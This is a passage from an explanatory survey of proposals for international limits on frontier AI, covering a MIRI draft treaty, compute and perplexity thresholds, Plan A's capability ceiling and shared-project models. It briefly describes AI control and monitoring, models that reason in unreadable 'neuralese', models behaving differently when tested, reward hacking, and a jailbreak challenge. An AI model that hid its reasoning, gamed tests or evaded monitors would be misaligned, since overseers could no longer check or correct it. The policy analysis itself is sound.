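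The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even under the drafters' own plan for finding chips. In that plan, states start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while the smallest clusters take up to two years. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

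Much of today's AI use would stay legal. Companies could keep running models trained before the agreement, including those that used far more than 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above that level, and anyone could download many of them, so a ban on using them would have been unworkable. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would also continue.

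### Outsiders and leavers

States outside the agreement would find it hard to get AI hardware because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, although members could cut off this access too. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

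Article XII allows "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies, and would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. The text also forbids the attacker to annex territory or overthrow a government. But a state that hasn't signed has not accepted these terms and could well respond as it would to any other attack.

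A member can leave after 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want to prevent a state from joining, building up a chip industry with the other members' help and then leaving.

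### The thresholds in chips and months

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one chip does about 10²¹ operations a month. Reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take a thousand chips about one month, or one chip about 80 years.

| Operations | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
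| 10²² (permission needed) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ (limit for older models) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | 5 years | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ (largest runs in 2025) | 500 years | 8 years | 1 month |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. On either assumption, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed the permission threshold unnoticed but would need years to reach the banned level.

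A large data centre could break the ban within a working day, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring rather than occasional visits. Hidden chips could also break the ban quickly. If 100,000 H100s were smuggled and only 1,000 of them stayed together in a secret facility, those 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor *g* every year. A model that takes C operations today will take C/*g*ᵗ after *t* years, and will come within a limit L when

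*t* = log(C/L) / log(*g*)

If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the limit is 10²⁴, C/L is 100. At *g* = 10, developers could legally train an equally capable model after two years. The table also shows when someone could train such a model in a year on 16 unmonitored chips, or on one.

| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | Within the 10²⁴ limit | 16 chips for a year | One chip for a year |
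|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The factor of 3 is the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. More recent estimates are mostly higher but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, but its results range from 2 to 400 and it describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent rate between 16 and 60, depending on how one averages the data.

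States could keep lowering the limit, but not for long. Even if it had to fall by only a factor of 3 each year to hold back the same abilities, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years. A single H100 can perform that much computation in 12 hours. States would then have to police ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

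Progress might slow under a limit, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work this way, developers who cannot train larger models will gain less from new ideas, and the times in the table are too short.

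This is encouraging for supporters of a limit, but the evidence is thin. The paper extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also points out that much of the progress probably comes from better data, which can include text written by stronger models. Under a limit on new training, today's strongest models could still write such text, unless inspectors kept the method off the approved list.

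### Banning research

Because of this erosion, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread over many sites outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body decides which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned research, and must punish people who carry it out.

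Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think that a halt would fail without them. They worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. They cite one estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of normal progress. A wholly new approach to AI might need so little computation that the limit would become irrelevant.

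One objection is that the ban's boundaries are vague. It covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities", and a researcher who finds a more efficient way to train a medical model may also have found a more efficient way to train a general one. The drafters would leave such cases to the research division, which would answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundaries, much as American officials decide which nuclear information is secret. They hope the ban will do little damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. This would give officials a lot of discretion, and in the United States the ban could also conflict with the right to free speech. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. A 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb might have tested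 whether this is constitutional, but the government dropped it.

The ban would also be intrusive. Governments would keep track of where AI researchers worked, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters reply that this would affect few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But restrictions on chip research would affect an industry with about a million employees, although the drafters suggest monitoring the companies rather than the individuals. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for using incentives as well as penalties.

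The small number of experts would help less if AI systems did the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes the MIRI draft as its starting point, lists the likely automation of AI research among the main factors in whether a ban could be verified. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, warns that such automation would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

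### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They respond to the concern about lost benefits by saying that people would keep existing models and could go on building specialised ones. This only partly answers the concern, because new general-purpose models would have to stay below 10²⁴ operations. For some time, the best ones available would probably be those from before the agreement, with whatever updates the limit of 10²³ operations allowed.

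Their main argument for a halt is the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI outperformed people at every task. No government would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction from a nuclear plant. But someone who accepts that estimate could still oppose a halt if they thought it would only postpone the danger, so the argument also depends on what researchers could achieve during a halt.

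Critics also fear that keeping track of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters concede that officials could abuse these powers, but consider the present course worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They mention safeguards, such as narrow legal authority and control by several countries, but do not explain in much detail how these would work.

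The drafters thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but they saw no political will to do so. They chose to let existing chips keep running, which makes a breakout faster. If states destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. With the chips intact, a violator could use 100,000 H100s to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about a month.

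Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, states would have to monitor even small clusters, and they could never be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. In August 2026 he still assumed that no existing model was catastrophically dangerous. He counts any model that can substantially help build a dangerous successor as catastrophically dangerous. The best models already do long technical tasks on their own, so this assumption may not hold for much longer.

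### Ending a halt

The burden of a halt depends on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues want theirs to continue until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it: years of proven success in alignment research, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Miotti would let the international agency lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, so the agency would be judging its own competence.

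Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI systems might not be able to solve the problem, and that people might not be able to trust their answers.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines which conditions should end a compute-limit treaty signed by China and the members of NATO. None of the earlier treaties that Finke surveys lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Most of them deal with states that want to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions for ending the treaty by four standards: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone could tell they had been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

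| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
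| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke considers tracking the risk the most important standard, and only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on it. But such progress is hard to define in a treaty. Finke describes a developer that paid people to try to make its AI system produce harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded on all ten test questions. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A treaty that counted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed the limit too early.

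Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If states could not agree on conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. States would raise the limit gradually as the agreed conditions were met, rather than abolish it at once. Plan A, a separate proposal, also has a limit that rises in steps.

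This postpones the hardest question, though five years of a working halt might make it easier to answer. Finke sees another weakness in any fixed time limit, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare for a new race.

The two plans also have different rules for leaving early. Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Members could therefore leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must wait a year and give up its chips, so it could not respond this way.

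In the MIRI draft, the United States or China can keep the limits in place indefinitely by vetoing any change. Under Finke's plan, a single state can end the halt by refusing both the proposed conditions and an extension. Finke suggests the agreement could instead name a smaller group of states whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase.

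## A shared ceiling that rises in steps

A halt stops development and leaves the question of restarting it for later. The main alternative is a *capability ceiling*, a ban on building AI above a stated level of ability. All parties raise the ceiling together as they learn to handle stronger systems. The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

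Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors think they would, and cheat when it benefits them. The story can therefore help show whether a wise US government could succeed with this plan, but not whether any US government would try it.

### From the deal to superintelligence

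In the story, several alarming advances convince the US government that events are out of its control and that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. The two countries reach a deal in 2029. China shares the American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months while the two governments set up audits of each other's chips.

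Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then go back to training and selling models, but only in data centres that both governments monitor. Each country keeps its own regulators, who can see the other side's rules and negotiate until the two sets match. In the early 2030s the companies train stronger models quickly, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. Other states get almost no vote, but those that follow the rules get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the income.

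This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, output would grow by double-digit and later triple-digit percentages a year. A separate cap would limit that growth, and a dividend would replace lost wages.

Under the proposal, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Systems at that level could do a great deal of useful research and would still resemble today's models, so today's imperfect alignment methods might work on them. If the methods fail, people could still contain these systems, which they could not do with a superintelligence. This containment, which researchers call *control*, is the main safeguard. The AIs run in guarded data centres, other companies' and countries' AIs watch what they do, and human monitors look at anything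 suspicious. Researchers also build a few deliberately misaligned AIs, under tight security, to learn what such systems would try.

The expert-level AIs spend the following years on alignment research. Their first job is to make themselves trustworthy enough for people to believe the rest of their results. Astral Codex Ten allows about ten years for the whole effort, though in the story it takes only about five. Around 2040, governments become confident enough to give aligned AIs the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI could refuse a launch ordered during a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten chose that date for the plot and would support waiting until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

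The transfer of power is probably the riskiest step. If governments had misjudged the AIs, they might be unable to take the power back.

Astral Codex Ten favors spreading the process over a decade or two rather than fifty years, mainly because it fears that a longer deal would fall apart. Russia and the United States kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Anyone cheating with hidden chips would also get closer to a dangerous system every year, and better chips and algorithms would eventually put such a system within reach of a university laboratory. Meanwhile, the world would go without AI's help against pandemics and other dangers.

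One reader of the announcement doubted that private companies would survive such a deal. The reader argued that a government would have a reason to make a deal with China only if it believed superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the authors think. A government that believed this would be very unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands when it had legal powers to take over the companies.

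### Open methods, guarded weights

Plan A's most unusual rule would require AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, including training code, algorithms and the results of experiments, more or less immediately. Today they keep this information secret. Plan A calls the policy "total research transparency". Companies would still withhold some training data and the *model weights*, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights would stay secret because anyone who has them can run the model. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run their own experiments on the newest models.

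To protect the weights, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte of information a second, and a copy of everything sent would go into a public database. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, could be sent out in 12 days if nothing else used the connection. For models of that size, the public record would matter more than the speed limit. Astral Codex Ten states that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, which would be true of a model that filled hundreds of terabytes.

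The authors expect openness to weaken the motive to race, because companies lead their rivals mainly by having better methods. If rivals can copy a new method as soon as it works, a company gains little by paying to discover it.

They give the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can read it to look for signs of deception. Neuralese might make models more capable, but people could no longer check their thinking. Many researchers would be sorry to lose this check, yet each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. With open research, every company could see that no competitor was working on it, and would know that its own breakthrough would help everyone else equally.

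Openness also reduces the reward for safety research, since competitors can copy the results of that as well. The proposal is to fund this research with large subsidies, or to let a company that invents a safety technique release stronger models than others for a time. If the deal collapsed, the two states would start racing again, nearly level and with few secrets from each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose small lead is public knowledge takes very large risks to keep it.

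The proposal's main argument for openness is that it would help regulators. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described outside scrutiny without such openness in the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, but not ask the company to describe its training process in detail. The staff member's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a handful of METR's own staff could discuss them.

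With open research, outsiders could examine the work themselves and discuss it freely with anyone. Scientists at rival companies, who know best what to look for, could point out violations. The METR author still expects governments to settle for something weaker, because total transparency would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

The plan's authors considered two more secretive arrangements. Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a secure site and auditors publish edited reports. Under *algorithmic security*, researchers and auditors stay inside for long periods and send out almost nothing. One of the authors estimated what each arrangement would give away:

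| | Methods that leak | Weights that leak | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The fourth column assumes that half of progress comes from better methods and data and half from larger training runs, whose results are in the weights. For total transparency, this gives half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent, or about 38 percent. The authors call the leak estimates very rough and would like security experts to make their own. If the figures are even roughly right, total transparency helps a secret project about five times as much as algorithmic security does.

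They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They also hope to leave few new methods to steal, because regulators would hold back research on better algorithms and most progress would come from adding chips, which guards can physically protect. With plenty of chips, companies could also use safer but less efficient methods, a loss of efficiency the authors call a "safety tax". But if the deal collapsed, both sides would have many more chips than they had at the start, so the plan includes an arrangement for destroying them.

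Guarding the weights has drawbacks for ordinary users, because nearly all AI would run in monitored data centres and companies could no longer release advanced open-weight models. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could then read almost everything, in a world where people do most of their work and planning with AI. The plan would let some consumers use AI without any record of their requests, but only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped the ban on open weights. He thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full halt.

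### Who decides where the ceiling is

"The level of top human experts" is hard to turn into a rule. A model can be better than any mathematician at finding proofs and worse than an average manager at running a project, so a treaty would have to name the abilities that count. Those that matter most for an intelligence explosion are skills in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, that these skills are also getting harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

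Plan A describes a dispute in 2031 rather than giving a formula. A Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let an AI learn on the job after its release and would be worth a lot of money. But regulators judge whether a model is safe by studying it before release, and this one could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

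*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out the most important part of an agreement, a procedure for settling disputes. States usually sign treaties to replace shouting and threats with such a procedure, as they did with the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Under Plan A, each government could cripple the other's economy by wrecking its data centres, so both would want to know how they would settle a disagreement before either did so. The paper suggests that the omission is deliberate, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

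One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose. He would welcome a better design, and thinks that even working things out case by case, with all research in the open, would be a big improvement over the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry that governments would refuse to sign something so loose. They would have less to argue about if the agreement used a number that both sides could measure.

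### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would use *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The proposal is for companies, but a treaty could use the same measure.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the model's "surprisal" is −log₂ *p*. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes this as the number of bits needed to record that token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal.

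Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. The perplexity is therefore 2² = 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of ½ would have an average surprisal of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so lower figures again mean better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, the model at 0.76 gave it 47 percent, and a model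 at 0.69 would give it 50 percent.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The developers would then set the next limit, with its own milestone.

A perplexity limit would still apply to an equally good predictor trained with fewer operations, so better algorithms would not weaken it as they weaken a compute limit. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast perplexity before a large training run.

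Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has suggested that the acceleration might be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, but he doubts that this explains the trend.

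It is harder to say what a limit at 0.70 would prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Comparing companies is also difficult because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Two models might both give a word a probability of ¼. If one reads the word as a single token, its surprisal is 2 bits and its perplexity is 4. If the other reads it as two tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit each, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to test every model on the same text, one that no developer had trained on.

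Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using this one as a limit. The most serious is that perplexity covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward the model for solving problems and giving good answers, and the measure misses whatever the model gains from it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI models, with a general index of ability beside them:

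| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but are 22 points apart in ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in ability, so a limit of 0.88 on text prediction would have banned it and allowed the more capable o3.

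Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the figure by how they arrange training or format the test. This is a bigger problem for a limit than for a ranking, because a limit gives developers a reason to make their models seem worse at prediction, which is usually easy.

The third drawback is that a limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Models trained by reward sometimes learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended.

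Evidence from open-weight models suggests that a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress if developers could still improve everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, or for a world with a limit, where companies would move their money to the methods that remained legal. Perplexity would probably work better as one of several measures than as the ceiling itself.

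Anthropic would track a combination of overall ability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are closer to what people fear, but they come from a company's internal records, so a rival government would have little reason to trust them without inspectors inside the company or the open research of Plan A.

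### Slow scaling or a halt

*AI 2040* also has a branch, called Plan S, in which the world stops large-scale AI development, much as it would under the MIRI draft. One of its authors said in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The two camps agree that an unrestricted race would probably end badly and that the United States and China would have to stop it together, but they disagree about how to use the time gained.

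Supporters of slow scaling want to use the extra years to get research out of AI. One of the plan's authors thinks that a good enough science of alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and a ten-year halt would provide only ten. Under slow scaling, many fast, capable AIs could do far more in the same period, and people would be studying the kind of system they had to make safe. He argues that if the world had paused before the transformer was invented, it would have had to throw away most of the resulting safety research.

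The same author gives a ten-year, well-executed Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. He gives 50 percent to ten years of strict compute limits with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent to no slowdown at all. These are one person's judgements about his own team's plan. The compute limits he describes are also stricter than those in the MIRI draft, which makes exceptions for safety tests. The 95 percent figure depends on good execution. If the deal had an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse brought the chance of a great future back to 20 percent, the overall chance would be about 58 percent.

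Supporters of a halt want to give people more time. One suggested using it to make humans more intelligent, because we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. An author of the plan answered that society was very unlikely to raise the whole population's intelligence even in 60 years, and that a small group of brilliant people might just build superintelligence faster. He thought a few decades could help in other ways, for example if people improved public debate about AI or developed reliable lie detectors.

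Each side also expects the other's plan to break down before it achieves its purpose. Plan A expresses doubt that a halt would last for decades. If it ended early, the world might have used up its political will and made little progress on safety. A government that had been ahead might also have lost its lead.

Supporters of a halt think Plan A lets the most dangerous activity continue. One commenter, who had only skimmed the plan, put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98 percent if AI research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter expects researchers to discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn, which would make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Under Plan A, they would publish it. Researchers published the transformer freely in 2017, and the leading companies built their models on it. The commenter would restrict what researchers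 may tell each other and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

An opponent of this idea argued that once both governments knew such a secret, each could run superintelligent systems on a few hidden chips without the other noticing, so neither would have much reason to trust the deal. The commenter replied that this would still be better than publication, but would probably end in extinction within three years. One of the plan's authors added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. He was open to stricter secrecy if there were the political will for it and a way to reduce that harm.

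Much of this dispute depends on how much computing power better algorithms need. If most discoveries help only in very large training runs, Plan A's monitored data centres would contain most of the danger, and publishing the methods would do less harm. If a small group could make the decisive discovery on a few chips, publication could be disastrous, and even a halt would work only as long as its ban on research held.

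Someone who had apparently worked on Plan A for months prefers a compromise in which states would allow better algorithms but tightly restrict the supply of chips, the reverse of Plan A. This person estimates that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of Plan A's authors counts the compromise among about five plans that can compete with his own.

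## One shared project as the only developer

Plan A would leave AI development to competing companies and try to keep any one from getting ahead of the others. Other proposals would move the work into a shared project. Some of these would set up a public laboratory and leave private developers alone, while others would make a single consortium the only legal developer of advanced AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping private companies and letting people and governments worldwide own them.

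A proposal's name doesn't reliably show what kind of project it describes. Many proposals use the label "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of governments funds and runs. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that had used the label, ranging from an institute that would test other people's models to a joint effort to build new ones.

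### A laboratory beside private developers

In late 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described a civilian CERN for AI in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. It would begin with a small group of companies and countries and work in four steps. First, the members would build chips and data centres so secure that nobody could take out a model's weights without many people noticing, because otherwise reckless groups would probably steal anything the members pooled. Second, they would pool their safety research, look for weaknesses in each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept. Third, they would combine their computing power and methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Fourth, they would share the results with the world, partly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

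The project could start small. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3 percent. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have made the same promise, so nobody would have to take a large risk alone.

Brundage doesn't want to replace private companies entirely, but he expects the project to become the leading developer over time. He leaves open whether competing with it would eventually be illegal, so the project could become a monopoly.

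European plans are more modest. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, estimates a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The yearly cost would be a little over 1 percent of what the world was spending on AI infrastructure in mid-2026. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for what countries other than the United States and China could do together. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from those countries or work in them, though the project would have to persuade many of them to move home.

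*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a CERN-style AI laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies and do little for safety. Its author thinks a project that merged those companies and paused their work would help but is unrealistic, partly because of the egos of the people who run them. The author would rather have governments agree on binding red lines and then create an inspectorate. This advice assumes that safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and the case for a laboratory is stronger if it mainly lacks research.

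At least one company leader has shown some interest in collaboration. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). But his answer applied only if all the other companies were willing, and getting them to agree is the hardest part.

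### A consortium with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a compute limit, for which the paper suggested 10²⁴ operations, as in Miotti's treaty. Cloud companies would have to block larger runs. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global compute cap, so that its researchers could study dangerous systems without having to race.

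MAGIC's staff would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand them and their limits. They would build more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example for medical research, because the consortium could share the discoveries with every member at almost no cost.

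The project's most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, its scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The facility might be in Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. Any state could join the ban and share in the benefits, but to protect the project's secrets, only a small, carefully vetted group would do the research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one closed laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

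Restricting chip imports is another way to enforce a monopoly. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a plan by Haydn Belfield in which a "CERN for AI" would centralise the training of frontier models. Only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments.

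Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would accept MAGIC. They also give no rules for how its members would vote, though those rules would matter a great deal if MAGIC were the world's only developer.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed such rules in January 2026. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The name comes from the US-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

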